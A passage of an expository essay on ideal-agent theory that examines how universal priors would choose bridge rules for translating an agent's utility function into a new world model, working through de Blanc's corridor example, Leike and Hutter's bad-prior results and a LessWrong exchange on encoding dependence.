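# Bad universal priors and the translation of values between world models

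## What is a bridge rule, and how would a universal prior choose one?

A bridge rule is a map from the states of one model of the world to the states of another. It comes from the theory of ideal agents, which asks how a reasoner with unlimited computing power ought to learn and act. Such an agent has a model of its world and a utility function, which assigns a number to each state in the model. When the agent replaces its model with a better one, the utility function is not defined on the new states. A bridge rule maps each new state to an old state, and the new state takes the old state's number.

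Usually many bridge rules fit the same pair of models. One way to choose among them is to use a universal prior, which gives positive weight to every hypothesis in a very large class and, in its standard form, more weight to simpler hypotheses. Universal priors work well in the theory of prediction but less well in the theory of action. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that a prior can satisfy every formal requirement and still make all actions equally good for an ideal agent with a finite lifetime, or hold the agent to a policy chosen in advance. No published proof seems to settle whether a universal prior over bridge rules can fail in the same ways.

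### Universal priors and AIXI

A Turing machine is a very simple abstract computer, and a universal Turing machine can run the programs of all the others. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a chosen universal machine, called the reference machine, print that object. A string of a million zeros has a low K, since a short loop prints it. A record of a million coin flips almost certainly has a K near a million, because no program that prints it is likely to be much shorter than a list of the flips. A different reference machine would give different lengths.

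In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff built a theory of prediction on this idea. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) describes it as a combination of algorithmic information theory, the field K comes from, and the Bayesian framework. In the Bayesian framework, every hypothesis gets a weight before any data come in, and the weight then rises or falls according to how well the hypothesis predicted the data. Algorithmic information theory supplies the starting weights. A hypothesis of complexity K starts with weight 2^(−K), so each extra bit of program halves the weight. A 10-bit hypothesis, for example, starts at 1/1024. The starting weights add up to at most 1 under the usual convention that no valid program is the beginning of another.

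Leike and Hutter add choices to prediction by using the standard reinforcement learning setup. At each step the agent takes an action and then receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The sequence of actions and percepts so far is the history, and a policy assigns an action to every history. An environment, written ν, gives the probability of each sequence of percepts for each sequence of actions.

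The class of environments is roughly as large as computability allows. It contains every environment in which no percept depends on future actions and for which a program can compute lower bounds on the probabilities that converge to them. The probabilities may add up to less than 1, which allows for environments that stop producing percepts.

A universal prior w on this class has to meet two conditions: the weight w(ν) is above zero for every environment ν, and all the weights together come to at most 1. The universal mixture, written ξ, is the weighted sum of all the environments,

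ξ(percepts | actions) = Σ_ν w(ν) · ν(percepts | actions),

and it works as one big predictive distribution. Simplicity appears nowhere in the two conditions. The weights 2^(−K(ν)) satisfy them, but so do a great many other weightings, some of them very odd.

AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, is the policy that maximises expected discounted reward when ξ supplies the probabilities. Discounting multiplies the reward at each step by a weight set in advance for that step, and the weights have a finite sum. If every weight after step m is zero, later rewards don't count and the agent has a finite lifetime m. No real computer could run AIXI.

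### Why a new model calls for a map

AIXI needs no bridge rule for its goal because its reward is part of its percept, and the format of its percepts stays the same however much it learns about what lies behind them. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) considers this approach but rejects it. He argues that people who build an agent care about what it does to the world, and that a reward signal is only a proxy, which the agent may learn to manipulate. He would rather define the utility function directly over states of the world.

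That choice causes a problem when the agent's model changes. De Blanc gives the example of an agent taught classical physics whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its model contains atoms, and temperature depends on how the atoms move, so its utility function is a function of atoms. Then the agent learns quantum mechanics, and its new model may not refer to atoms. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, using "ontology" to mean a model together with the things it contains. The agent can still predict outcomes, but it can't rank them until something translates its utility function into the new model.

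Programmers could in principle write a new utility function for each new model, but only if they understand the model, and they may not understand one that the agent has learned for itself. De Blanc therefore has the programmer specify the utility function once, on a concrete model, and looks for a systematic procedure to translate it to other models, ideally before the agent is switched on.

His procedure takes the old model O₀, the new model O₁ and the old utility function U, and builds a map φ from O₁ to O₀. The map runs backwards, from new to old, because the question always concerns a new state and the values sit with the old ones. The translated utility of a new state s is U(φ(s)). De Blanc lets φ be stochastic, so that it may send s to several old states with certain probabilities. The translated utility is then an expected value:

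U′(s) = Σ_o φ(o | s) · U(o),

where o runs over the old states and φ(o | s) is the probability that the map sends s to o.

### How de Blanc chooses the map

De Blanc sets three requirements for φ. It should depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states. If the models are isomorphic, meaning identical except for those names, φ should be the isomorphism. If they are nearly isomorphic, φ should be nearly an isomorphism. The third requirement rests on the idea that both models describe the same reality, so each should resemble it and therefore resemble the other.

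To make "nearly" precise, he considers only finite models with hidden states. At each step, the model takes in an action, moves to a new hidden state with probabilities that depend on the action and the previous state, and produces a sensor reading that depends on the current state. Each action x has a matrix T^x of transition probabilities, and another matrix, A, gives the probabilities of the sensor readings. Every column of these matrices is a probability distribution. Both models must have the same actions and the same sensor readings.

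The fitting also uses a second map, from old states to new, which de Blanc writes φ⁻¹ although it need not be a true inverse. There are then two ways to work out what an action does in the new model. One is to apply the new transition matrix. The other is to translate the new state into old states with φ, apply the old transition matrix, and translate the result back with φ⁻¹. A good pair of maps makes the two results agree, and does the same when the roles of the old and new models are swapped. Computer scientists call two systems bisimilar when each can simulate the other in this way, and de Blanc looks for the maps that come closest to achieving this.

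He measures the gap with the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For a true distribution p and an approximation q it is the sum of p·log(p/q) over all outcomes. It is zero when the two are equal and infinite when q gives no chance to something that p allows. Write D(P ‖ Q) for the sum of the divergences between matching columns of two matrices. De Blanc chooses φ and φ⁻¹ to minimise

Σ_x D(T₁^x ‖ φ⁻¹T₀^xφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σ_x D(T₀^x ‖ φT₁^xφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹).

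The first two terms test the new model against the old, and the last two the old against the new. (The formula as printed in the paper has an extra factor in each of the two sensor terms, with which the sizes of the matrices do not match. De Blanc's own description in words gives the version above.)

Readers have asked why de Blanc uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence. In the discussion thread *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one of them points out that it is not symmetric and wonders whether this would make an agent change models erratically. This is less of a problem for de Blanc's sum of divergences than for a single divergence, because swapping the two models, and φ with φ⁻¹, doesn't change the sum. A broader objection in the same thread, which is harder to answer, is that choosing a model and a way to upgrade it involves so many unsolved philosophical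 problems that looking for algorithms is premature. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says that it would not be tractable for large models.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) defines a map similar to φ but stricter. Two functions, λ and λ̂, describe the same items using different sets of features, and a "linear ontology translation" is a linear map Ψ for which Ψ∘λ̂ = λ, so the translated description must equal the other one exactly. De Blanc's sum ranks the candidate maps even when none matches perfectly, as in his own example.

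### The corridor that turns out to be longer

In the example, an agent at first believes that a corridor has four cells in a row. It can move left or right, and a move into an end wall leaves it where it is. Its sensor reads "left end", "right end" or "neither". Its goal is to stand at the right end, so U is 1 for cell 4 of this model and 0 for the other cells. Then the agent discovers that the corridor has five cells. No map between the two models can make them agree perfectly, because getting from the left end to the right end takes three moves in the old model and four in the new one.

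De Blanc fitted the maps by hill climbing, a search that starts from random values and keeps making small improvements until none is left. He found several local optima and reports the best of ten runs:

| New cell | Where the fitted φ sends it |
|---|---|
| 1 | old cell 1 |
| 2 | old cell 2 |
| 3 | old cell 2 with probability 0.503, old cell 3 with probability 0.496 |
| 4 | old cell 3 |
| 5 | old cell 4 |

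Each end cell in the new model maps to the matching end cell in the old one, and the new middle cell splits almost evenly between the two old cells it might correspond to. The translated utility is 1 for new cell 5 and 0 elsewhere, so the agent should still go to the right end, as almost anyone would expect.

De Blanc says that translating from one model to the other and back nearly recovers the starting point. That is a fair description of four of the five new cells. The two end cells return to themselves with probability 1, and new cells 2 and 4 do so with probability 0.715. It is a poor description of the middle cell, which by his own figures returns to itself with probability 0.276, less than its probability of landing on each of its neighbours.

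The transitions show the same weakness. If the agent moves right from new cell 3, the new model puts it in new cell 4 with certainty. On the detour, φ sends new cell 3 to old cell 2 or old cell 3 with about equal chances. The move right turns these into old cell 3 or old cell 4, and φ⁻¹ maps the result back to the new model. The detour ends in new cell 5 with probability of about 0.50 and in new cell 4, the correct answer, with only 0.36. Since the true outcome is certain, the divergence for this column is −ln 0.36, or about 1.02. So under the best available map, the two models agree rather badly in the middle of the corridor. With the goal at the right end, this mismatch does not affect the translated utility.

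### Eight bridges

The fitted φ is a mixture, unlike a deterministic bridge, which sends each new state to exactly one old state. A deterministic bridge is observation-matching if each new state has the same sensor reading as the old state it is sent to. In the corridor, de Blanc's sum already rules out deterministic bridges that are not observation-matching. For example, a map that sent new cell 5 to a middle cell would give the reading "right end" zero probability, making the first sensor term infinite.

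There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 of these bridges. New cell 1 must go to old cell 1, the only old cell with the reading "left end", and for the same reason new cell 5 must go to old cell 4. New cells 2, 3 and 4 all have the reading "neither", as do old cells 2 and 3, so each of the three new cells can go to either of the two old ones. Each bridge can have a three-digit name that lists the destinations of new cells 2, 3 and 4, in that order. Bridge 223, for instance, sends new cells 2 and 3 to old cell 2 and new cell 4 to old cell 3.

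For de Blanc's goal the choice makes no difference. All eight bridges send new cell 5, and no other cell, to old cell 4, so all eight give the translated utility 0, 0, 0, 0, 1. Now change the goal. Let the agent want to be in old cell 2, with utility 1 there and 0 elsewhere:

| Bridge | Utility of new cells 1 to 5 when the goal is old cell 2 |
|---|---|
| 222 | 0, 1, 1, 1, 0 |
| 223 | 0, 1, 1, 0, 0 |
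| 232 | 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 |
| 233 | 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| 322 | 0, 0, 1, 1, 0 |
| 323 | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 |
| 332 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 0 |
| 333 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |

The eight bridges give eight different utility functions. The differences affect what the agent does, because it has no action for standing still and every move from a middle cell takes it out of that cell. In the old model, the agent could be in old cell 2 at most every second step. Under bridge 233, it can still score at most every second step, by stepping in and out of new cell 2. Under bridge 223, it can walk back and forth between new cells 2 and 3 and score at every step, which was impossible in the old corridor. Under bridge 333, no cell in the new corridor has any value, so it does not matter what the agent does.

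The sensor cannot distinguish between the eight, but the structure of the corridor lets De Blanc's sum rule out 222 and 333. Under 222, no new cell goes to old cell 3, so the detour from the old model through the new one assigns zero probability to arriving there. In the old model, however, a move right from old cell 2 leads to old cell 3, so the divergence is infinite. The same argument with left and right exchanged rules out 333.

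Bridges 223 and 233 are the ones that keep the cells in order and use both of the old middle cells. They are mirror images, so de Blanc's sum gives them the same score, about 7.3 in natural-log units when each is paired with its best φ⁻¹. His fitted mixture scores about 6.9, computed from his rounded printed matrices. Splitting the middle cell therefore scores slightly better, but an agent that has to choose between the two unmixed bridges needs something else to break the tie.

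### Bridges to the senses and bridges to values

The phrase "bridge rule" also has an older use in this literature that does not involve values. In *Bridge Collapse*, Bensinger (2014) discusses how a model of the physical world connects to the agent's own sense data. A theory about atoms or tiles does not by itself imply anything about a stream of colours, so a sensory bridge rule is needed to link a state of the world to the experience of it.

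The simplest designs treat the link as an axiom. The environment outputs a 0 or a 1, and the agent receives the same digit as input. Bensinger objects that an agent with such an axiom cannot represent some plain facts about physical machines, such as that a falling anvil could smash its sensor and end its experience. He wants to replace the axiom with many sensory bridge hypotheses, each with a probability that evidence can change, and adds that "they need a sensible prior."

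His illustration is an imaginary agent called Cai, which believes it is a black tile in the centre of a small grid. Tiles are white, grey or black and change by fixed laws. Cai sees only cyan, magenta and yellow, and assumes that these colours come from the four tiles next to it. Suppose Cai's first hypothesis has a uniform bridge, in which black tiles look cyan, white tiles yellow and grey tiles magenta. The physics then needs awkward exceptions to fit the colours Cai has seen. Neighbouring grey and white tiles swap shades, except that certain white tiles turn black when their neighbours block them in, and so on. A second hypothesis puts the exceptions in the bridge instead, so that grey tiles to the north look cyan, as if they were black. The physics then needs only one law, under which neighbouring grey and white tiles swap shades and nothing else ever changes.

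Both hypotheses fit everything Cai has seen so far, and they predict different colours later on. A simplicity prior compares them by total length. If the programs for the physics and for the bridge are separate, the weight of the pair is

2^(−K(physics)) × 2^(−K(bridge)) = 2^(−(K(physics) + K(bridge))),

and a bit that Cai saves in the physics and spends on the bridge leaves the weight unchanged. Neither part can safely go free of charge. With free bridges, a nearly empty physics could account for any experience whatever, since the bridge would do all the work. With free physics, the cheapest theory might be a world made of objects that look just like Cai's sensations.

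A bridge that carries values has a different job from one used for prediction. In the corridor, the agent has already adopted the five-cell model, which makes all the predictions. It uses bridge 223 or 233 only afterwards, to work out what a cell is worth. Both bridges imply the same sensor readings and the same effects of every action, so the agent can't decide between them as Cai does, by waiting to see what colour comes next. A longer bridge also can't be offset by simpler physics, because the new model is the same under every bridge and only the bridge's length can vary.

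Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) makes a similar division in a technical report. According to MIRI's summary, *New report* (2015), he separates a problem of induction, in which an agent must use sense data to infer a universe that contains it, from a problem of interaction, in which the agent must achieve complex goals in that universe. Sensory bridges belong to the first problem and bridges for values to the second. From here on, "bridge rule" on its own means a bridge for values.

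### Selection and averaging

Neither de Blanc nor Leike and Hutter put a universal prior on bridges of this kind. The construction is nonetheless a short step from their definitions. Take a class of computable bridges from the new model to the old: all of them, or only the observation-matching ones. Let K(φ) be the length of the shortest program that makes the reference machine print the bridge φ, and give φ the weight

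w(φ) = 2^(−K(φ)).

As with environments, this is the standard example of a universal prior, but there are many others. Any weighting qualifies if it gives every bridge in the class a positive weight and the weights sum to at most 1.

There are two natural ways to get a utility function out of such a prior. The first is selection. Take the bridge φ* with the largest weight, which under the standard prior is the one with the shortest program, and discard the rest:

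U_sel(s) = Σ_o φ*(o | s) · U(o).

If two bridges tie for the largest weight, selection needs a further rule to break the tie. The second way is averaging. Keep all the bridges, translate the utility with each of them, and add up the results in proportion to the weights:

U_avg(s) = Σ_φ w(φ) · Σ_o φ(o | s) · U(o).

The weights may total less than 1. Dividing each weight by the total would multiply all the utilities by the same positive number, so an agent that maximises expected utility would rank its options the same way.

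Averaging treats the bridge as uncertain, much as AIXI treats the environment, and U_avg is the counterpart of the universal mixture. Selection is more like a scientist settling on the simplest theory and working with it. In the corridor with old cell 2 as the goal, U_avg for a new cell is the total weight of the bridges that send it to old cell 2. If all eight bridges had equal weight, each middle cell would get 0.5, and the agent would have no reason to prefer one middle cell to another.

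Because the formula is linear, averaging over many bridges gives the same answer as using a single stochastic bridge that is their weighted average. De Blanc's fitted map, φ, is, up to rounding, the average of bridge 223 with a weight of about 0.503 and bridge 233 with the remaining 0.497. He found φ by minimising a sum of divergences, without any prior over bridges, but it translates a utility function the same way as averaging over the two bridges with those weights.

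Selection and averaging give different results when the leading bridges are close in length, and 223 and 233 are likely to be very close. A program for 223 can number the cells and subtract 1 from every number above 2. A program for 233 can do the same for every number above 3, so the two programs differ only in one constant. Leaving aside the other six bridges, suppose that 223 takes 10 bits and 233 takes 11 on some reference machine. Then 223 has twice the weight of 233. If old cell 2 is the goal, selection gives the middle cell of the new corridor a utility of 1, and averaging gives it 2/3 when the two weights are scaled to total 1. If another machine encodes a 3 in fewer bits than a 2, so that the two lengths are swapped, selection gives the middle cell 0 and averaging gives it 1/3.

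## Why does the choice of machine fade in prediction but not in choosing actions or bridges?

In the corridor, swapping two program lengths of 10 and 11 bits was enough to change the middle cell's value. But in the theory of prediction, changing the machine does little harm, and the proof of this is short.

### What a change of machine costs a predictor

Take two universal machines, U and V. Since U can run the programs of any machine, there is a program that makes U behave exactly like V. Put this program, usually called a compiler, in front of any program for V, and U prints what V would have printed. If the compiler is c bits long, then

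K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c for every string x.

A second compiler gives the same kind of inequality in the other direction, and the two inequalities together are the invariance theorem. The compiler constant c depends on the two machines but not on x, so it is the same for a ten-digit string as for the contents of a library.

Solomonoff's predictor, M, gives each string x a weight M(x), the sum of 2^(−length) over the shortest programs whose output begins with x. It predicts the next bit by comparing the weights of the two continuations. Young (2026) derives the matching inequality for these weights in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*: every string's weight on U is at least 2^(−c) times its weight on V.

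A limit on errors follows. Count as the error at each step the probability that M gave to the bit that did not come. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, state the bound in its current form. If a k-bit program computes the sequence, then the errors over the whole infinite sequence add up to at most

k ln 2 + O(1),

where O(1) is a constant that does not depend on the sequence.

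To see why, let p_n be the probability that M gave to the bit that came at step n. The error is 1 − p_n, which is never more than ln(1/p_n). Over the first N steps, these logarithms sum to ln(1/(p_1⋯p_N)), and the product p_1⋯p_N is at least M's weight for the first N bits. That weight can't fall much below 2^(−k), because the k-bit program alone contributes about that much. The total error is therefore at most ln(2^k) = k ln 2, apart from the constant.

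Ignoring the constant, the predictor makes at most about 69 errors on a sequence with a 100-bit program. On a machine where the program for the same sequence is 1,000 bits longer, the limit rises to about 762. That is eleven times as many errors, but over a billion predictions it is still less than one in a million.

A similar bound holds for sequences with real randomness. If a k-bit program computes the probabilities, the expected sum of the squared gaps between M's probabilities and the true ones is at most about 0.35k, again plus a constant. Rathmanner and Hutter conclude that M converges to the true distribution with probability 1. Hutter shows in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* that if a predictor that knows the true distribution from the start makes only finitely many errors, so does Solomonoff's.

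The same thing happens when an agent compares two hypotheses. Suppose the first is that a coin always lands heads, the second is that the coin is fair, and a change of machine moves the odds 20 bits in favour of the second. Each head doubles the odds in favour of the first, so twenty heads in a row cancel the change. It would take 1,000 heads to cancel a change of 1,000 bits.

The delay can still be long. Young points out that a bad enough machine makes the error bound as large as you like. Leike and Hutter give a simple case in which every program on the machine is longer than m bits. The bound then allows at least m errors, so it guarantees nothing useful about the first m predictions.

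The guarantee is also weaker for a sequence that is only partly predictable. Bauwens and Kuznetsov study sequences in which a computable pattern fixes some of the bits, as when every second bit repeats the one before it. Classification tasks have this form, because the learner has to predict only the labels and not the inputs between them. Errors on the fixed bits go to zero, but for some patterns their sum grows without limit, though very slowly. The sum of the squared errors stays finite.

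### The mixing lemma

The invariance theorem covers a change from one machine to another. It is often more convenient to change the weights directly, and Leike and Hutter prove a small lemma that makes this easy. Let w be a universal prior over environments whose weights a program can approximate from below, and let ξ be its universal mixture. Let ρ be any environment in the class. Choose two rational numbers, q above zero and q′ at least zero, with q + q′ at most 1. Then

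ξ′ = qξ + q′ρ

is also a universal mixture.

To prove this, we multiply every weight in w by q and then add q′ to the weight of ρ. Every weight stays positive because q is positive. The old weights summed to at most 1, so the new ones sum to at most q + q′ ≤ 1. A program can still approximate the weights from below. With these weights, the weighted sum of the environments is qξ + q′ρ, as required.

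So with q = 0.01 and q′ = 0.99, an agent's designer can put 99% of the weight on a single environment, however strange or complicated, and the prior still meets the formal definition of universality. Young cites a proof by Wood and colleagues that, for sequence prediction, universal mixtures and universal machines give exactly the same class of predictors, so reweighting the hypotheses is another way of choosing a machine.

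Even this extreme reweighting does limited harm to prediction. The new mixture gives every string at least 0.01 times its old probability, so the bound on total error rises by at most ln 100, or about 4.6. If the favoured hypothesis is wrong, this soon becomes clear from the data.

Leike and Hutter state the lemma for environments, but the proof works just as well for bridges. Take a universal prior over a class of computable bridges, multiply all its weights by q, and add q′ to the weight of one bridge φ₀. All the weights are still positive and their sum is still at most 1. With averaging, the translated utility becomes

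U′_avg(s) = q · U_avg(s) + q′ · U_φ₀(s),

where U_φ₀ is the utility that φ₀ alone would give. If q′ is close to 1, φ₀ settles nearly everything. With selection, it is enough to make q′ large enough for φ₀ to have the largest weight. What matters then is whether later observations can undo the change, as they do for a predictor.

### What AIXI never tries

A predictor finds out at every step whether it was right, whatever it predicted, but an agent finds out only what happened after the action it took. AIXI's guarantee is therefore narrower. Leike and Hutter cite a theorem of Hutter's that the value AIXI expects from its own policy converges, with probability 1, to the policy's true value, which they call on-policy convergence. The theorem does not cover the value of actions that AIXI never takes.

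A small calculation illustrates how much this can matter. Suppose an agent lives for 1,000 equally weighted steps and pulls one of two levers at each step. It knows that the left lever always gives a reward of 0.6. It has two hypotheses about the right lever, that it always gives 0.9 and that it always gives 0, and one pull of that lever would show which is true.

Let p be the prior probability of the good hypothesis and m the number of steps in the agent's life. If the right lever is good, trying it at the start gains 0.3 on every step, or 0.3m in total. If it is bad, the trial costs 0.6, once. A trial is therefore worth making only if

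p × 0.3m > (1 − p) × 0.6,

which means that m has to be more than twice the odds against the good hypothesis.

On a machine that gives the two hypotheses equal weight, the agent tries the right lever at once. Suppose a different machine shifts the odds by ten bits, to 1,024 to 1 against the good hypothesis. Trying the right lever is then worthwhile only if the agent has more than 2,048 steps, so an agent with 1,000 steps never tries it. If the right lever does give a reward of 0.9 per pull, the agent collects 600 when it could have had 900. Yet its predictions are perfect, because it expects 0.6 from each pull of the left lever and gets it, and no reward it receives is ever evidence against the bad hypothesis. For a predictor, the same ten-bit shift would cause at most about seven extra errors over its whole lifetime.

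With a longer life, this agent would try the lever, but a larger change of machine would stop it again. Leike and Hutter attribute the problem to discounting, which gives the agent a reason to start collecting rewards as soon as possible, when it knows little and relies heavily on its prior. If it then explores too little, it keeps the prior's biases. They conclude that AIXI can have no invariance theorem, and their constructions cause much worse failures than a neglected lever.

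The evidence is still available, because the two hypotheses about the right lever predict different results from pulling it. An agent that pulled it, even by accident, would learn which one is true.

### Rival bridges get the same evidence

Bridges from the same new model don't disagree about anything the agent could see. Let D be a record of the agent's actions and sensor readings, and let φ and φ′ be two bridges from the new model O₁ to the old one. By Bayes' rule, the odds between the bridges after seeing D are

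w(φ)/w(φ′) × P(D | O₁, φ)/P(D | O₁, φ′).

O₁ alone determines the probability of every reading after every action, so both probabilities in the second fraction equal P(D | O₁) and the fraction is 1. The odds therefore stay at their prior value, w(φ)/w(φ′), for any D the new model allows, however the agent chose its actions.

No one seems to have published this argument for bridges, though it needs only Bayes' rule and the assumption that the agent receives no information about values, such as a person's labels on particular states. The argument holds even if the agent is uncertain of the new model, because evidence against O₁ lowers the weight of every bridge from O₁ by the same proportion, so the odds between those bridges don't change.

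The nearest published parallel is in Leike and Hutter's proof about the dogmatic prior. It uses an environment that behaves exactly like the universal mixture as long as the agent follows a chosen policy, so nothing the agent observes during that time can change the odds between the two. That tie ends when the agent departs from the policy, whereas the tie between bridges would remain whatever the agent did.

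Suppose the shortest programs for two such bridges take 40 and 55 bits, which gives the first bridge odds of 32,768 to 1 (2^15). On another machine the programs take 52 and 47 bits. The difference has moved by 20 bits, from 15 in favour of the first bridge to 5 in favour of the second, and the odds are now 1 to 32. If the agent selects a single bridge, it uses the first on one machine and the second on the other. If it averages over the two, the change is almost as large, since the first bridge's share of their combined weight falls from 99.997% to about 3%. Twenty heads cancelled a change of this size in the coin example, but here even a trillion sensor readings would leave the odds at 1 to 32.

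The agent could use its readings to test each bridge against the old model's forecasts, but in the corridor this test would reject both 223 and 233 once the agent had moved in each direction from the middle cell. Bridge 223 sends this cell, new cell 3, to old cell 2. A move left from old cell 2 leads to the left end, so the forecast is the reading "left end", but the agent arrives in new cell 2 and reads "neither". Bridge 233 sends new cell 3 to old cell 3, so it fails in the same way when the agent moves right and the forecast is "right end". After only one of these moves, the agent would have rejected whichever bridge that move happened to test.

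The agent also doesn't need to move to find this out, because the five-cell model already implies both failures. This is therefore a structural test, like de Blanc's sum, and it leaves the same tie between 223 and 233, so the choice between them still depends on the prior.

### Can evidence wear away a factor of 2^K?

In 2015, people on the forum LessWrong argued about a very similar problem in the comments under a post called "Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions". *The Role of Physics in UDT* (Squark, 2015) follows up that post. UDT is updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses its responses by their expected value under its original prior, without updating that prior.

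Squark wanted a utility function that an agent could apply to any possible universe, and represented a universe as an infinite string of bits, weighted by Solomonoff's prior. In the post's example, an agent wants as many gliders as possible. Gliders are small travelling patterns in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. To let the agent look for gliders in other universes, Squark fixed an encoding f, which pairs every possible history of the grid with a string of bits. The encoding works much like a bridge, since it connects an unfamiliar description of the world to the one in which the agent's goal makes sense.

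Squark argued that the choice of encoding has only a marginal effect. Replacing an encoding f with another encoding g multiplies the probabilities by a bounded factor of roughly 2^K, where K is the complexity of the conversion between the two.

A commenter replied that 2^K is a large factor. Squark answered that changing the universal Turing machine has an effect of similar size, and that such differences become negligible for agents with a lot of evidence. The commenter doubted that this applied here. People accept the factor in ordinary Solomonoff induction because it causes at most about K errors, but in Squark's construction it multiplies utilities, and an agent does not receive evidence about utilities in the same way. The commenter added that one could design an encoding in which gliders appear only if the universe has some silly property, so that the agent would in effect care about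 that property.

Squark replied with three encodings. The first writes an empty cell as 0 and a full cell as 1, the second swaps the digits, and the third determines each cell from all the bits up to that point. An agent inside a Game of Life affects the number of gliders in much the same way under all three, although the strings of bits look completely different.

The commenter was not persuaded, and described an encoding f built to control the agent. One takes a short rule that names a silly action for everything the agent might see, and chooses f to give more weight to histories in which that action is a good idea than to those in which it is a bad one. Histories of both kinds nearly always fit what the agent has seen, because it knows only part of the state of its world. Such an encoding need not be much longer than the rule itself. In the last reply of the exchange, Squark accepted that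 the prior over histories depends on f in this way, but said that it depends just as strongly on the choice of universal machine, and that an encoding that makes the agent do something silly has to be about as complex as a machine that does the same.

The commenter has the better of the argument. Squark's bound is sound as a limit on how far the weights can move, but a bounded change in the weights can still reverse a decision. The corridor is enough to show it. Give old cell 1 a utility of 1/2, old cell 2 a utility of 1, and the other two cells nothing. As before, consider only bridges 223 and 233, with averaging. Machine A needs 10 bits for 223 and 11 for 233, and machine B has the two lengths the other way round:

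| | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|
| Utility of new cell 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Utility of new cell 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Utility of new cell 3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Average per step, walking between new cells 1 and 2 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Average per step, walking between new cells 2 and 3 | 5/6 | 2/3 |

New cells 4 and 5 are worth nothing on either machine. No weight has changed by more than a factor of 2, yet over a long life the agent on machine A does best by walking between new cells 2 and 3, while the agent on machine B does best by walking between new cells 1 and 2. Both agents predict every reading correctly, so no reading will ever give either of them a reason to change.

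Squark's appeal to evidence is partly right for the original construction, where the encoding affects how probable the agent thinks various histories are. Some of those histories differ in what the agent will see, so observations can separate them, and to that extent the factor of 2^K fades. The factor does not fade between histories that fit everything the agent has seen and differ only in what its next action would achieve, and the commenter's controlling encoding relies on exactly those histories. Squark's defence fails entirely for bridges between two given models, because the rival bridges agree about every observation.

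The last reply compares a bad encoding to a bad machine, and the comparison seems fair. But it isn't reassuring, because Leike and Hutter proved in the same year that an agent that has to act can't safely ignore the choice of machine.

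## Can a universal prior leave the agent indifferent between all outcomes?

It can if the agent has a finite lifetime. Leike and Hutter's indifference prior comes from a universal machine that scrambles the agent's actions so that no action is better than any other.

### Scrambled actions

Suppose an agent lives for one step and has two actions, 0 and 1. On an ordinary machine U, its universal mixture gives a 0.9 chance of a reward of 1 after action 1 and a 0.2 chance after action 0. The reward is otherwise 0, so the agent takes action 1.

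We can build a machine U′ whose programs consist of one extra bit followed by a program for U. If the extra bit is 0, U′ runs the rest unchanged. If it is 1, U′ swaps the two actions before passing them on. Every program for U now has two versions of equal length, and so of equal weight. The chance of a reward becomes ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.2 = 0.55 after either action.

For a lifetime of m steps, each program starts with a string s of m bits, one for each step. The operation xor leaves an action alone if the matching bit is 0 and flips it if the bit is 1, so the definition of the machine is

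U′(sp, a) = U(p, a xor s),

where p is a program for U and a is the sequence of actions. After step m the actions go through unaltered. U′ is still universal, because m zeros in front of any program for U give the original behaviour. Its mixture is

ξ′(percepts | a) = 2^(−m) · Σ_s ξ(percepts | a xor s),

where s runs over all 2^m strings. For any fixed a, the string a xor s also takes each of the 2^m possible values exactly once. A different a gives the same terms in a different order, so the sum doesn't change. The first m percepts therefore don't depend on the first m actions, and later rewards don't count. Every policy has the same expected reward, which makes every policy optimal.

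The agent can't overcome this indifference by learning. Suppose it lives for two steps in an environment that, before the scrambling, gives a reward of 1 for each action 1 and nothing for action 0. It takes action 0 first and gets a reward, so it knows that the first bit of s is 1. But the second bit is independent of the first, so both actions are still equally likely to be rewarded at the second step. The machine needs a separate bit for each step because, if a single bit governed both, the first reward would reveal it and the agent could collect the second reward for certain.

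The proof also works for k actions instead of two if we number them from 0 to k − 1 and replace xor with addition modulo k, under which they form a cyclic group.

Leike and Hutter consider U′ unnatural because it has no program of m bits or fewer. They also point out that the machine depends on m, and that the theorem fails if the agent's lifetime is lengthened while the machine stays the same. But part of it still holds, because the same reordering of terms works for percepts after step m. The agent therefore expects its first m actions to have no effect on anything, before or after step m. An agent that lives for m + 10 steps still has no reason to prefer one action over another in the first m steps, and only its last ten actions can matter to it.

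A designer can also easily break the indifference. By the mixing lemma, the designer can put 99% of the weight on ξ′ and 1% on some single environment ρ. Every policy scores the same under ξ′, so ξ′ adds the same constant to each policy's total, and the best policy for the mixture is whichever is best for ρ.

In a LessWrong discussion, *versions of aixi can be arbitrarily stupid*, one commenter calls the paper's results another application of David Wolpert's no free lunch theorems, which show that an algorithm that performs well on some problems must perform worse on the rest. Another replies that those theorems concern finite problems. Both remarks fit the indifference prior, which gives equal weight to 2^m scrambled versions of every environment, so each policy's losses in some versions balance its gains in others, but only for a finite number of steps.

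### Scrambled values

The trick also works for bridges if the machine scrambles the old states instead of the actions. No one seems to have published this short step.

We number the old states from 1 to n and arrange them in a ring, so that state 1 follows state n. A rotation by j moves every state j places along the ring. Let V be a universal machine that prints bridges. A second machine, V′, reads a block of bits that picks one of the n rotations, then reads a program for V. It prints the bridge that V would have printed, with the rotation applied to every destination. All n blocks have the same length (if n is not a power of 2, some bit strings of that length go unused). One block picks the rotation by zero, so V′ can still print every bridge and its prior is still universal.

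On V′, a bridge and its rotated versions all have the same complexity, since the shortest program for one becomes a program for any of the others with a change of block. They therefore have the same weight. In the corridor there are four rotations, and two bits are enough to pick one. If the goal is de Blanc's original one, the right end, bridge 223 and its rotated versions give these utilities:

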